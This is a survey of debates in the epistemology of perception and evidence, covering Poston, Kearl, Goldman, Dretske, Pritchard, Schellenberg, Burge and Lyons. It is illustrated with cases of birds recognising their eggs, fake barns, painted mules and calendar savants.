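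Feldman has a similar example in which an expert and a novice look at a hornbeam tree. *Experience, plausibility, and evidence* (Poston 2024) uses it to argue that background information is needed in every case. Poston claims that an experience justifies a belief only if the believer has independent grounds for finding it plausible that such experiences reliably indicate whether the belief is true. "Plausible" here means only that the probability isn't low. It is plausible that ten coin tosses will give four or five heads, though the probability is only 45%.

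Poston gives the example of a yellow bird in the eastern United States. Goldfinches outnumber yellow cardinals there by roughly a million to one, so a brief glimpse of a yellow bird gives hardly any reason to believe that it is a cardinal. Suppose a skilled observer identifies 99% of yellow cardinals correctly and mistakes only one goldfinch in a thousand for a cardinal. Her judgment that she sees a cardinal still only reduces the odds against it from a million to one to about a thousand to one. If she knew that a yellow cardinal had been visiting the garden and thought the bird was equally likely to be either species, the same glimpse could make her 99.9% confident that it was a cardinal. Her eyesight and skill are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from her background information.

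Michael Bergmann accepts that the expert needs background knowledge but denies that everyone always does. He distinguishes *learned* from *unlearned* responses to experience. A response is learned if the person first had to find out independently that the experience goes with the truth of the belief, as an expert who identifies birds at a glance once did. A response is unlearned if it is hardwired or automatic and needed no such discovery. Bergmann thinks some unlearned responses can justify beliefs without background information. The belief that something is red might be an example, and Feldman and Conee also leave this possibility open.

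This distinction doesn't quite match the everyday one. Many birds learn what their own eggs look like, but they may never find out independently that eggs with that look are theirs. On Bergmann's definition, their response could be unlearned even though experience has shaped it. Jeremy's new ability also counts as unlearned, because he didn't first find out what 48 speckles look like. But Norman's clairvoyant beliefs also seem to be unlearned responses, so being unlearned can't be enough for justification. Bergmann says only that *some* unlearned responses are fitting.

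Poston thinks Norman's case shows why background information is needed. Norman has no reason to find it plausible that his feelings about the President's location are reliable. Goldman argued in 1986 that Norman should go further and doubt that he has the power, since he would surely have noticed some signs of it by now. The argument relies on the absence of such signs, so its strength depends on how likely he was to notice them. If Norman had been clairvoyant for years, he probably would have noticed. But Jeremy has had his ability only since this morning, so his lack of a track record is no evidence against it.

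Lyons uses a case to argue that a belief can be justified without background information. Nyrmoon belongs to an alien species that is naturally clairvoyant. As an infant he learned to make sense of the signals he received, just as human infants learn to see, but he is so unreflective that he has no beliefs about how reliable he is. One day he senses, correctly, that his house is on fire. Lyons says he is justified in believing it. Poston replies that learning to attend to the signals and sort them would have given Nyrmoon plenty of evidence that they were reliable, even if he never drew that conclusion.

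That may be true of Nyrmoon as Poston imagines him, with parents who train him and many chances to check his predictions, but it isn't obviously true of every creature that learns. A bird can get better at recognizing its eggs without noticing that it has improved, or even being able to consider the question. Poston says that frogs have no beliefs, and that children who have beliefs also have a great deal of background information. A boy who believes that his dog Lassie is in the yard has seen many things before and found them where he thought they were. But he had no such record of success when he first saw something. If experience never justifies anything without a background, it is hard to see how he could have got a background of justified beliefs from experience. Poston denies that evidence is built up from a foundation, so he needn't think that justification starts with any single experience.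 Someone who thinks evidence is built up that way has good reason to prefer Bergmann's view.

Sometimes experts can't say which signs they are responding to. Amia Srinivasan imagines Nour, a British woman of Arab descent who has dinner at a friend's house and comes away convinced that her friend's father is racist. He is, and she unconsciously picked up on subtle signs of it, but she can't recall anything he did that would show it. Srinivasan thinks that Nour knows he is racist. Poston says that whether her belief is reasonable depends on her background evidence. If her impressions of this kind have proved right before, it is reasonable. If she has no such experience and no other relevant background, it is as unreasonable as Norman's.

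### Is being good at reasoning just more evidence?

*Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence* (Kearl 2023) begins with an expert ornithologist, Ed, and a novice, Neil, who hear a song that sounds to both of them like a bird of prey. Neil concludes that it is one. Ed is more cautious and concludes that it is either a bird of prey or another bird imitating one. Each conclusion is reasonable, because Ed's training has made him alert to mimics and Neil has never considered them.

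Kearl agrees that evidentialists can explain this. Ed knows that a song like this comes from either a bird of prey or a mimic, and Neil doesn't. But Kearl objects that evidentialists have to explain *every* relevant difference in competence by saying that the more competent person has further evidence linking what they both observe to the right conclusion. That explanation seems wrong for abilities so basic that people need them to learn anything else, such as the ability to generalize from examples.

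Kearl illustrates the problem with three people who each know that an urn contains 100 balls and see that the first 99 drawn are black:

- Larry works out that this makes it probable that the last ball is black, and so believes that it is.
- Moe's most trusted colleagues tell him, misleadingly, that the 99 draws *don't* make this probable. He accepts what they say but comes to believe anyway that the last ball is black.
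- Curly has worked out the same thing as Larry, but his colleagues mislead him about whether the draws *and* that further claim together make it probable that the last ball is black. He believes them, and still concludes that it is black.

Kearl admits that Moe isn't fully rational but thinks he gets something right. Huckleberry Finn also gets something right when he helps Jim escape from slavery while believing it is wrong. If Moe's competence at generalizing consisted of evidence that the draws support the conclusion, his colleagues' testimony would have taken it away, but he still seems competent.

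This judgment about Moe is open to dispute, because his colleagues gave him a good reason to doubt the inference, and many people think it's unreasonable to believe a conclusion while accepting that the evidence doesn't support it. Curly's case leads to a stronger argument. If Larry needs further evidence that the 99 draws support the conclusion, he also seems to need evidence that the draws and this further evidence together support it, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll made this point in a story about a tortoise who accepts some premises but won't draw the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles keeps adding the premise that the conclusion follows from those already accepted, and each time the tortoise accepts it but still doesn't draw the conclusion. At some point, a person has to be able to infer something without relying on another premise.

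An evidentialist could instead count the ability as evidence, since it is part of the person's mind. Kearl replies that it would then be *idle* evidence, because the ability to generalize only lets a person use the 99 draws, and it is the draws that make it more likely that the last ball is black. Kearl therefore proposes that people with this basic ability are justified in drawing simple conclusions from examples, unless they have reasons for doubt, even without evidence that the examples support the conclusion.

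Probability theory provides another reason to think that something other than evidence affects how confident people should be. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, and the first 99 drawn are black. Someone who started out thinking that every number of black balls from 0 to 100 was equally likely should be about 99% confident that the last ball is black. Someone who started out thinking that a separate toss of a fair coin decided each ball's colour should still be only 50% confident, because on that assumption the colours of the other balls don't affect the probability that the last one is black. Both people have seen the same draws, and neither needs to have had any evidence about how the urn was filled. Kearl notes that Bayesians treat such starting points as standards for judging evidence, not as further evidence. But the two people differ in their assumptions, not in how well they can reason,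 so this doesn't show that ability affects what evidence supports.

Someone could see the same 99 black balls as Larry but be unable to generalize from examples at all. Kearl holds that this person would have no justification for believing that the last ball is black. An evidentialist could reply that the draws support the belief just as strongly for him, but that he can't base a belief on them. On this view, he would have propositional justification but couldn't have doxastic justification.

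Kearl anticipates this reply and says that competence can affect propositional justification too, as it does in Ed's case. But by Kearl's own account, Ed's competence consists of background evidence, so it doesn't follow that an ability that isn't evidence can also affect propositional justification.

### Where the expansion defence stops working

The expansion defence works well for the woodpecker, the hornbeam and the mimic, because in each case we can say what the expert knows and the novice could learn. It also works for Jeremy once he has counted some speckles and found that he was right. On the morning of his birthday, it works only if the hen already looks different to him. If his experience is the same as before, anyone who thinks evidence supports the same beliefs for everyone has to say that he isn't justified yet. That isn't absurd, since Jeremy might want to count the speckles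 before trusting such a surprising ability.

The defence does not work for basic reasoning. Larry's reasoning ability can't come entirely from further premises, because he would need some reasoning ability to use them. An evidentialist can still say that the evidence supports the same conclusion for everyone, including people who can't draw it. A similar choice arises for calendar savants, who can name the weekday of a distant date but can't say how they do it.

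A harder test, adapted from an example of Peter Markie's that Kearl discusses, involves two gold prospectors. Gus is good at telling gold by sight. The other prospector is desperate for money and tends to see gold whenever he finds something yellow. Both look at the same nugget, and it seems to both of them to be gold. Ordinarily their track records would differ, so suppose that neither has found anything before, and that they have the same background beliefs and no idea how good they are at spotting gold. On Markie's view, Gus's belief is better supported because it comes from knowing how to identify gold. But there is no further evidence to explain the difference. Someone who rejects the relativity of support has to say that the nugget's appearance supports the belief equally for both men, however much more reliable Gus is. The two birds with the buried egg, one much better than the other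 at judging from speckles, raise the same problem.

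## Theories that tie knowledge or evidence to telling things apart

Gus seems to have something the desperate prospector lacks, and even if it isn't further evidence, it may be knowledge. If both men correctly believe that a nugget is gold, perhaps only Gus knows it, because only he would have noticed if it had been fool's gold. Some philosophers have based theories of knowledge, or of evidence itself, on this ability to tell things apart.

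### Twins and barns

Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, proposes that people know something only if they can tell the actual situation from every *relevant alternative*. These are possible situations in which the belief would be false and which are serious enough to matter. In one example, Sam sees Judy in the street and correctly believes she is Judy, but her identical twin, Trudy, could easily have been there instead. If Sam would have mistaken Trudy for Judy, he doesn't know that he is looking at Judy. He can know it if he regularly identifies the twins correctly, even if he has no idea which features he relies on.

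In another example, Henry is driving through the country with his son and says, "That's a barn." It is a barn, and it's in plain view, so normally we would say he knows it. But suppose the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry has just arrived and hasn't seen one yet. Now most people hesitate to say he knows, because he would have called one of the fakes a barn too.

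Goldman points out that Henry's justification is the same in both versions. So being unable to tell two things apart can prevent someone from having knowledge without making their belief less reasonable. Suppose the UV-blind bird is looking at one of her own eggs. She may know that it is hers in a valley without cuckoos, but not in a wood where cuckoos copy the speckles perfectly, because there she would have accepted a copy. If she has the same grounds in both places, an evidentialist will say that her belief is equally reasonable in both.

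It is hard to say which alternatives are relevant. Goldman asks whether Henry would still know if the only fake barns were in Sweden. Henry's circumstances alone may determine which alternatives are relevant, or the answer may depend partly on who is talking about him, since people who have just been discussing Descartes's evil demon take stranger possibilities seriously. Goldman is attracted to the second view but officially stays neutral.

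Goldman also considers a rival explanation, on which Henry lacks knowledge because there is a truth, that the district is full of fakes, which would destroy his justification if he learned it. Goldman thinks this is too strict, because there is nearly always some truth like that. Still, it shows one way a missing cue could matter to a creature that can't detect it. Suppose the UV-blind bird has, by a fluke, laid an egg without a mark. She correctly believes the egg is hers, but she would have reason to doubt it if she learned that the mark was missing. The missing mark doesn't make her belief unreasonable, but on this theory it stops her from knowing whose egg it is.

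Some mistakes a person would make don't threaten knowledge. Oscar sees a dachshund in a field and believes that it is a dog. Wolves also visit the field, and he would mistake a wolf for a dog. Goldman says that Oscar still knows the dachshund is a dog, because a wolf would have looked quite different to him. The alternatives that threaten his knowledge are *perceptual equivalents*, situations that would produce the same belief through an experience that is the same in every way that matters to the belief. Which situations are equivalent depends on the perceiver. Seeing Judy and seeing Trudy may be equivalent for Sam but not for their mother, and training or illness can change which situations are equivalent for one person.

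Sam could fail to tell the twins apart in two ways. They might look exactly alike to him, or he might see that their eyebrows differ but never have learned which eyebrows are Judy's. Goldman accordingly divides the perceiver into a part that turns stimulation into experiences and a part that turns experiences into beliefs. Either part can fail to distinguish things that differ. The UV-blind bird has the first problem, and the second would affect a bird that sees ultraviolet but has never learned that her eggs have a mark.

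Neither bird knows that an egg is hers if unmarked copies are common. But only the second bird experiences the blank shell, although, like the novice looking at the woodpecker, she can't tell what it means. So to work out what evidence a creature has, we need to know where its discrimination fails as well as what it can discriminate.

### Zebras and painted mules

In an example of Fred Dretske's, a visitor to a zoo sees a striped animal in a pen marked "Zebra". It is a zebra, but a cleverly painted mule would have looked the same to her. Most people would say that she knows it is a zebra. If so, she should be able to work out that it isn't a painted mule, since no zebra is a mule. Yet many people doubt that she knows this, because she hasn't checked for paint.

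Dretske accepts both judgments. He rejects the principle that if someone knows one thing and recognizes that a second follows from it, they also know the second. In *Epistemic Operators* (1970), he discusses a similar case, in which someone sees a red wall. If the wall is red, it isn't a white wall lit to look red, but people seldom check the lighting.

*Tell Me Something I Don't Know* explains the zebra case through Dretske's idea of a *conclusive reason*, a reason that a person would not have had if the belief were false. If the pen held no zebra, it would probably be empty or hold some other ordinary animal, and the visitor wouldn't have had an experience like this one. So her experience is a conclusive reason to believe the animal is a zebra. But it isn't a conclusive reason to believe the animal isn't a painted mule, because a painted mule would have given her the same experience.

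Dretske makes the same claim about reasons for belief. Searching a church and finding nobody gives you a good reason to believe that the church is empty, but no reason to believe that the building is a church, which you may simply have assumed. Likewise, seeing the speckles might give the UV-blind bird a reason to believe that the egg is hers, but no reason to believe that it isn't a perfect copy.

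This can't be right about how confident she should be. If the egg is hers, it isn't a copy, so "it isn't a copy" must be at least as probable as "it is mine". Dretske includes "in relation to our evidence it is probable that" among the phrases for which his claim holds, which contradicts probability theory. But something close to his claim is true. Suppose that before the visitor looks, she thinks there is a 60% chance that the pen holds a zebra, a 0.01% chance that it holds a painted mule, and a 39.99% chance that it is empty. Then she sees stripes. The probability of a zebra rises to about 99.98%, and that of a painted mule to about 0.017%. Looking has given her strong evidence of a zebra and, if anything, a tiny bit of evidence of a painted mule. She can still be almost certain that it isn't a painted mule, but only because she thought from the start that painted mules were very rare.

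### Evidence that favours without discriminating

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard distinguishes evidence that *discriminates* between two possibilities from evidence that merely *favours* one of them. A zoologist who can recognise a mule by its ears has discriminating evidence. The visitor doesn't, but her background knowledge favours a zebra, because she knows that painting a mule takes trouble, that the zoo has little to gain from it, and that somebody would probably find out. Pritchard thinks that she can therefore know the animal isn't a painted mule, although she couldn't tell one from a zebra by looking. On his view, she needs to discriminate a zebra only from more ordinary alternatives, such as a horse. So he can keep the principle that Dretske gives up.

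The animal's appearance has a likelihood ratio of 1 between a zebra and a perfectly painted mule, so it doesn't change the odds between them. Those odds heavily favour a zebra because of what the visitor knows about zoos. Similarly, when nine in ten eggs are the UV-blind bird's own, she can't tell her egg from a perfect copy, but if she has experience of how rare foreign eggs are, that experience favours "mine" by nine to one. When copies are as common as her own eggs, neither the egg's appearance nor her experience of how common copies are gives her evidence that it is hers.

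One objection is that Pritchard's visitor can tell zebras from painted mules after all, since knowing that she is looking at one and not the other seems to be the same as being able to tell which it is. In *Epistemological Disjunctivism* (2012), Pritchard answers an objection of this type by arguing that people can know which of two situations they are in without being able to discriminate between them, because favouring evidence can be enough. This seems right. If Sam knows that Trudy is in Peru, he can know that the woman in front of him is her twin Judy, even if he couldn't pick Judy out with the two side by side.

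But favouring evidence doesn't always amount to knowledge. In *Entitlement*, Burge imagines someone about to draw a ball from a collection in which nine-tenths of the balls are red. It is reasonable to believe that the ball will be red, but even if it is, the person may not have known it. In the same way, the UV-blind bird's nine-to-one odds can make her belief reasonable, but she probably doesn't know that the egg is hers.

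### Capacities as the source of evidence

Susanna Schellenberg gives discrimination a larger role than Goldman does, because she uses it to explain where perceptual evidence comes from. In *The Origins of Perceptual Knowledge*, she holds that perceiving is using *perceptual capacities*, whose function is to discriminate particular things and single them out from their surroundings. These things can be objects, events or instances of properties, such as the redness of this tomato. Each capacity is defined by what it functions to single out, so the capacity for red differs from the capacity for vermilion. People have a capacity if they could single out a thing of the right type when awake, well placed and in good light, so someone who has never come across a red object can still have the capacity for red.

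People can also use these capacities without singling anything out. In Schellenberg (2013), *Experience and Evidence*, Percy sees a white cup on a desk, and Hallie has a hallucination that she couldn't tell from Percy's experience. Hallie uses the same capacities as Percy, but hers single nothing out. Schellenberg says both have *phenomenal evidence*, which depends on how their surroundings seem to them. Percy also has *factive evidence*, which depends on the cup he actually sees and is guaranteed to be accurate. So he has more evidence than Hallie that there is a cup, although neither of them could notice the difference.

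Schellenberg argues that even a hallucination provides evidence. When people direct their senses at their surroundings, the surroundings seem a certain way, and she holds that being in such a state is evidence that they are that way. Many philosophers would dispute the last step. Timothy Williamson thinks that Hallie's evidence is only that it *seems* to her that there is a cup, and that she gets this evidence by attending to her own experience. Schellenberg replies that animals can hallucinate without a concept of seeming, and that they must get evidence from their hallucinations because they act on them. This isn't a strong argument, since an animal can also act on fear or hunger.

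In her main argument, Schellenberg claims that we can explain what Hallie's capacity is only by describing what it does when it works, just as we explain a failing heart by saying that hearts pump blood. So even when the capacity fails, it is still linked to the things it is supposed to single out, and Schellenberg thinks this link makes it rational to trust the senses. She denies that the capacity has to be reliable, because a capacity to single out red things would still have that function even if it usually failed.

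Evidentialists can accept all this, but neither they nor their opponents have to. Schellenberg says that her claim about what evidence experience provides is neutral on how evidence relates to justification.

### A perceiver without the capacity

The UV-sighted bird can single out the plain colour at the end of the shell, in ultraviolet as well as in other light, so she has evidence that the mark isn't there. The UV-blind bird has no phenomenal or factive evidence for or against the mark being there. She couldn't hallucinate a mark either, because that would take the same capacity as seeing one. The same is true of Ada and the colour of her ball.

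Someone can also have a capacity and not use it. In Schellenberg (2019), *Accuracy Conditions, Functions, Perceptual Discrimination*, Miriam looks at a painting with a speck of dust on its frame. The speck is big enough to see, but she is thinking about something else and doesn't single it out. Schellenberg says she therefore doesn't see it. So Miriam has no perceptual evidence of the speck, just as the bird has none of the mark. Unlike the bird, she could have got some by paying attention, as the professor could have by looking at his newspaper. We might criticise her for not paying attention, but not for ignoring evidence she had.

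Perceptual capacities can also be more or less specific. Schellenberg says that Dylan could see a scarlet patch by using her capacity for scarlet or her capacity for red. Someone who had only the capacity for red would get evidence that the patch was red, but none that it was scarlet.

Schellenberg gives two definitions of having a capacity, and they may differ on the UV-blind bird. The 2019 definition concerns what a perceiver could do in a situation that includes having the relevant sensory apparatus. Read literally, this might give the bird a capacity that she would have if she had different eyes. Schellenberg (2015), in *Phenomenal evidence and factive evidence defended*, says instead that capacities depend on what people can do "as currently constituted", without intensive training. That fits the bird better, but it raises a problem about people who lose their eyes and still have visual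 hallucinations. As currently constituted, they can't single out anything red by sight, yet on Schellenberg's view a hallucination of red uses the capacity to do so. On either definition, the bird has no evidence about the mark, because she isn't using such a capacity when she looks at the egg.

All of this supports the relativity of possession but not the relativity of support, because Schellenberg holds that the capacities a person uses and the character of their experience always vary together. If two people have the same experience, they are using the same capacities and have the same phenomenal evidence. So Jeremy has new phenomenal evidence on his birthday only if hens now look different to him.

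### Is the experience enough?

McGrath, in *Schellenberg on the Epistemic Force of Experience*, doubts that we need capacities to explain evidence. Using a capacity doesn't generally give people evidence that they are using it. You might please your neighbour by playing the piano without knowing that you are pleasing them. McGrath suggests that Percy has evidence about the cup simply because his experience has a certain *content*, which is that this cup is white. On this view, his capacities may explain why he has the experience, but they add nothing to its value as evidence. Similarly, suffering is bad because it is suffering, whatever brain processes produce it.

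Schellenberg replies that content can't be enough, because a hope that the cup is white also represents it as white, and hopes aren't evidence. McGrath would say that an *experience* with this content is evidence, but Schellenberg wants to know what makes experiences special. She answers that experiences use capacities whose function is to single out what is there. McGrath could say that it is a basic fact that experiences are evidence, but Schellenberg thinks we should settle for that only if every explanation fails.

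McGrath also asks where a capacity gets its function. The function might come from past contact between the perceiver's ancestors and the world. But then Swampman, an exact copy of a man, created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp, would have no perceptual evidence, and Schellenberg says he has as much as anyone. Schellenberg replies that we can know a thing's function without knowing its history. That is true of ordinary hearts, but they do have a history. It is less clear why Swampman's heart, which has no such history, should have the function of pumping blood rather than making a thumping noise.

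This dispute makes little difference to the case of the birds. The UV-blind bird has no perceptual evidence about the mark on either view, because she has neither a capacity to single it out nor an experience that represents it.

McGrath's more important objection concerns identical twins. According to Schellenberg, if Sam sees Judy, he has evidence that he is looking at Judy, even if he can't tell her apart from her identical twin, Trudy. McGrath compares Sam to someone who passes the radio host Bob Edwards in the street without knowing what he looks like. Seeing Edwards gives this person no reason at all to believe that Edwards is there. Similarly, someone without perfect pitch who hears a middle C has no reason to believe that it is a C.

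Schellenberg agrees about both cases but denies that they conflict with her view. She argues that the listener hears a particular pitch, and that the experience need not include the fact that people call it C. The listener has reason to believe that *that* pitch is present, and merely fails to recognise it as a C.

If this is right, Schellenberg's theory covers only some of the abilities that affect what people can reasonably believe. A musician with perfect pitch and a listener without it might have the same perceptual evidence about a note, but only the musician could reasonably believe, just from hearing it, that it is a C. As with the expert and the novice, we would still have to work out whether the musician has further evidence or gets more out of the same evidence.

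### Evidence that makes no noticeable difference

Adam Pautz questions whether factive evidence makes Percy's belief any better justified than Hallie's. In an example of his that Schellenberg discusses, Hallie is hallucinating a white cup. The hallucination stops, and at the same moment someone puts a real white cup where she seemed to see one. Nothing seems different to her. Pautz says it would be capricious and irrational for her to become more confident at that moment that there was a cup. Schellenberg agrees that it would be capricious, because Hallie wouldn't be responding to any reason, but still holds that the evidence for the cup is now better.

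This reply rules out a natural explanation of why the UV-blind bird has no evidence about the mark, which is that the mark's presence or absence makes no difference the bird could notice. The arrival of the real cup makes no difference that Hallie could notice either, yet Schellenberg counts it as giving Hallie new evidence. Schellenberg must instead say that the bird has no evidence because the mark never plays any part in its perception, whereas the cup comes to play a part in Hallie's.

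Pautz also argues that if Percy and Hallie would both express their evidence by saying "that cup is white", ordinary probability theory makes it equally certain for both that a cup exists. Schellenberg replies that how people would express their evidence is a poor guide to what their evidence is. She holds that Percy's evidence gives the existence of the cup a probability of 1, and Hallie's gives it less than 1.

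A probability of 1 seems too high for someone in Percy's position. Suppose that one in a thousand of the cups he seems to see is a hallucination, and he can never tell which. If he were 99.9% confident each time, he would be perfectly calibrated, and nothing he could notice would allow him to do better. He couldn't follow a policy of being certain only about real cups, any more than the UV-blind bird could follow one of accepting only marked eggs. Perhaps Percy's evidence is better when the cup is real, but he can't use that fact to set his confidence.

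Another of Pautz's examples concerns degrees of justification. Percy looks at two tomatoes whose shades of red he can only just tell apart. He has excellent reason to believe that both are red, but only a weak reason to believe that their shades differ. Schellenberg holds that justification gets weaker as more of a perceiver's capacities fail to single out what they are supposed to. That doesn't explain Percy's weaker reason, because his experience of the tomatoes is accurate. Hit and false-alarm rates provide a better explanation. If Percy registers such a tiny difference only slightly more often when there is one than when there isn't, his evidence is weak in the same way as the weak-sighted bird's. Schellenberg can't easily say this, because reliability plays no part in her theory.

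Ram Neta asks why the early stages of vision don't provide evidence. David Marr's theory of vision includes a stage called the *primal sketch*, which also seems to have the function of singling things out. Schellenberg replies that this stage belongs to the visual system, not the person, so it doesn't give the person evidence. The same distinction could apply to a bird. If her eyes reacted to ultraviolet but the signal only adjusted her body clock, she would still have no evidence about the mark.

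### How many capacities?

Jonathan Cohen worries that Schellenberg's view has people using too many capacities at once. A single look at a scarlet patch could count as a use of the capacity for scarlet, the capacity for red and many others, and a success for one might be a failure for another. Schellenberg answers that only the capacities in use count. Dylan might use her capacity for scarlet at one moment and her capacity for red at the next. Schellenberg thinks she doesn't need to explain how we could find out which one Dylan is using. That may be true for Schellenberg's purposes, but we would need to find out which one it is to know whether Dylan has evidence that the patch is scarlet.

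Hornett (2021), in *Perceptual capacities, discrimination, and the senses*, rejects Schellenberg's way of dividing up capacities and argues that there are only a few broad ones, which are closely tied to the senses and can be better or worse in many respects. This view fits the weak-sighted bird, who seems to have the same capacity as the UV-sighted bird, only worse. One could even describe the UV-blind bird as having ordinary colour vision with a narrower range. But her evidence about the egg shouldn't depend on whether we say she lacks a capacity or has a poor one, since she registers nothing about the mark either way.

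A more basic objection is that people can perceive things without discriminating them from anything. French, in *Review of The Unity of Perception*, imagines someone who wakes from a dreamless sleep, hears one loud organ note for about 30 seconds, and falls straight back to sleep. The experience seems to contain nothing else to tell the note apart from. If French is right, perception can provide evidence without any act of discrimination. Evidence could still depend on *having* the ability to discriminate, since the sleeper may be able to tell the note from silence or from other notes. But Schellenberg's theory would have to change to allow this, because it requires the perceiver to use the ability.

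### Warrant without reasons

Tyler Burge also bases the justification of perceptual beliefs on the believer's abilities, but he doesn't think these abilities have to provide reasons. He uses *warrant* roughly as many philosophers use "justification", and divides it into two kinds. Some beliefs are warranted because the believer has reasons for them. Others have what Burge calls *entitlement*, which is warrant without reasons. He thinks most of our perceptual beliefs are warranted in this second way.

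Burge argues that a reason must be able to serve as a step in reasoning, and that perceptions can't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* compares the content of a perception, as Burge understands it, to a topographical map, and the content of a belief to a sentence. Nobody can draw a conclusion from a map the way they can from a premise. Burge also argues that small children and animals seem to have warranted perceptual beliefs, although they may not be able to reason from their experiences. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* describes Burge's opposition to "hyper-intellectualistic" views, which imply that young children and higher animals know nothing because they can't offer reasons.

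According to Burge, believers are entitled to a perceptual belief if it comes from a reliable ability that is working well on this occasion. The reliability must come from the way the ability is connected with the things the beliefs are about, not from an accident. If a kindly scientist secretly wired someone to a truth-finding machine, its results wouldn't come from that person's own ability. The believer doesn't need to understand any of these conditions. In a passage that *Explaining Perceptual Entitlement* quotes, Burge defined entitlement as warrant that believers need not be able to access fully "even on reflection". He now distinguishes it instead as warrant whose force doesn't come from reasons, because he has come to think that people could have reasons that never become conscious.

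A warranted belief can be false. Burge calls a mistake a *brute error* when the perceptual system works well but the circumstances mislead it. The UV-blind bird may make a brute error when she accepts a cuckoo's egg with perfect speckles, since her eyes are working as well as they can.

However, Burge counts a belief as perceptual only if it is about features that the perceptual system itself represents, such as colour and shape, so "this egg is mine" doesn't qualify. He doubts that anyone's visual system represents X-ray machines as such, though an expert may recognise one without thinking about it. Burge allows that the expert can be entitled to believe it is an X-ray machine if the automatic association between the look and the machine is reliable and works well. A bird that had learned to associate certain speckles with her own eggs could be entitled to her belief in the same way, without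 considering how good she is at recognising eggs.

Similarly, JD, the sighted subject who sensed walls in the facial vision experiment, could be entitled to believe that a wall was ahead without knowing whether he heard it or felt it. But because he kept walking into the wall at first, he might not have been entitled to that belief until he got better at sensing it.

On Burge's view, a belief is defective if the creature holding it ignores accessible information against it, so the UV-sighted bird can lose her entitlement when she sees the blank shell. Creatures that can deliberate can also go wrong by failing to do so when deliberating would affect their warrant.

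Dretske holds that we are entitled to beliefs that a responsible person could not help forming. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that this shows only that such beliefs are blameless. Burge's view avoids the objection because he requires that the ability behind the belief be reliable. The encyclopedia also describes Michael Williams's objection to Dretske that people who are entitled to a belief must be able to defend it against appropriate challenges. If that were true, most young children would lack many of their entitlements, and presumably all birds would too. But it is odd to make a bird's warrant depend on answering challenges that nobody could put to it.

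On Burge's theory, Gus has an advantage that he doesn't have on Schellenberg's. Burge says that the same type of belief can be warranted for one person but not another because their abilities differ in reliability. Gus could therefore be entitled to believe that the nugget is gold while the desperate prospector is not, even though it looks the same to both of them and they have the same background beliefs. Whether this is a case of the relativity of support depends on whether the look of the nugget is evidence. If it is, the same evidence warrants the belief for Gus and not for the other man. If it isn't, because perceptions can't be reasons, something other than evidence makes the difference. Someone who thinks that evidence supports the same beliefs for everyone could accept this second possibility, but would have to give up evidentialism.

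## Whether the same evidence supports the same belief for every believer

Suppose the look of a nugget is evidence that it is gold, and Gus and the desperate prospector both have exactly this evidence. According to what Lyons calls *evidence essentialism*, it cannot support "this is gold" more strongly for Gus than for the prospector. On this view, if something is evidence for a hypothesis for one believer at one time, it is necessarily evidence for that hypothesis for every possible believer at every time. *Evidence contingency* is the denial of this view. The relativity of support is the version of evidence contingency on which differences in ability can change what the evidence supports.

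The two views disagree about whether support is a relation between two things or three. For an essentialist, it relates a body of evidence *e* to a hypothesis *h*, so one can ask whether *e* supports *h* without saying for whom. For someone who accepts contingency, that question is incomplete without a believer *b*, much as one can't say whether a suitcase is easy to lift without saying who will lift it. The relevant facts about *b* could be abilities, surroundings or evolutionary history, so not every argument for contingency is an argument about abilities.

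Essentialism is the more common assumption. Lyons points out that philosophers of science have traditionally treated confirmation as a relation between evidence and hypotheses alone. Bayesians let the effect of an observation depend on the believer's other beliefs, but he says that once those beliefs count as part of the evidence, nothing else about the believer seems to matter.

### Savants and guessers

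One can set out Lyons's case for contingency like this:

1. Two people can base the same belief on the same evidence.
2. The belief can be better justified for one of them because that person is better at this kind of thinking.
3. Neither person bases the belief on the ability, so the ability isn't part of the evidence.
4. So the same evidence can support a belief more strongly for one person than for another.

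His main examples are calendar savants, who can often name the weekday of a date decades away in less than a second. Most people could work out the weekday of 27 January 1927 only slowly. Someone who knows that 27 January 2027 is a Wednesday can count back a hundred years, which is 36,525 days, or 5,217 weeks and six days. Counting back six days from Wednesday gives Thursday.

Suppose Cal is a calendar savant and Nora isn't, and both know the rules of the calendar and today's date. Asked what day of the week another date falls on, both immediately say "Thursday". Cal is nearly always right about such questions, while Nora is right about one time in seven. Cal's belief seems justified and Nora's doesn't, although both know facts that determine the answer. Lyons also mentions the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who seems to have intuited truths that others could reach only by guessing or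 by long proofs. He admits that Ramanujan's case is largely anecdotal, but psychologists have studied calendar savants extensively.

The expansion defence targets the first premise, and Lyons accepts that it sometimes works. If two people see litmus paper turn blue and conclude that a solution is alkaline, but only one knows what blue litmus means, they have different evidence. It is harder to say what evidence Cal has that Nora lacks, since she knows all the rules he knows. The answer depends on what makes one thing evidence for another, and Lyons considers three accounts of this.

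### What makes something evidence

On the *informational* view, evidence supports a hypothesis if it entails the hypothesis or makes it more probable. This is an essentialist view, because what entails what is the same for everyone. But it implies that Nora has conclusive evidence for "Thursday". It also implies that everyone has conclusive evidence for every truth of logic, however obscure, because any evidence entails such truths.

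A defender of this view could add that Cal knows he is good with dates. Lyons replies that a good track record can't strengthen an inference that is already conclusive. He also says that this addition tries to explain why Cal is justified, when we needed to explain why Nora *isn't*.

A fairly natural explanation of that is that Nora knows she is guessing. This gives her, unlike Cal, a reason to distrust her answer. To test Lyons's argument properly, we have to remove this knowledge, for example by supposing that Nora feels so certain of "Thursday" that she doesn't realize she is guessing.

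Another reply is that Nora lacks evidence of the connection between the calendar rules and the answer. Goldman, in *Toward a Synthesis of Reliabilism and Evidentialism?*, quotes a similar claim from a later paper by Feldman and Conee. They say that if what a person knows entails a proposition in a way too complex for her to follow, she isn't justified in believing it until she learns of the connection. Goldman objects that people can reason well without having learned any principles of logic, and that someone who learned them would still have to apply them. Carroll's tortoise, for example, accepts such a principle but still doesn't draw the conclusion.

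On the *phenomenal* view, the evidence includes an experience of the answer seeming true, or of seeing that it follows. If Cal has this experience and Nora doesn't, they have different evidence. The essentialist can then say that anyone with Cal's experience would have the same support.

Lyons thinks this view faces a dilemma about what counts as such an experience. If almost any inclination to believe something counts, fallacies that feel right will justify their conclusions. For example, Lyons mentions a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but ten feels like the obvious answer. If the experience must also include seeming to be aware of what makes the proposition true, people rarely have it, even when they make simple inferences that are clearly justified.

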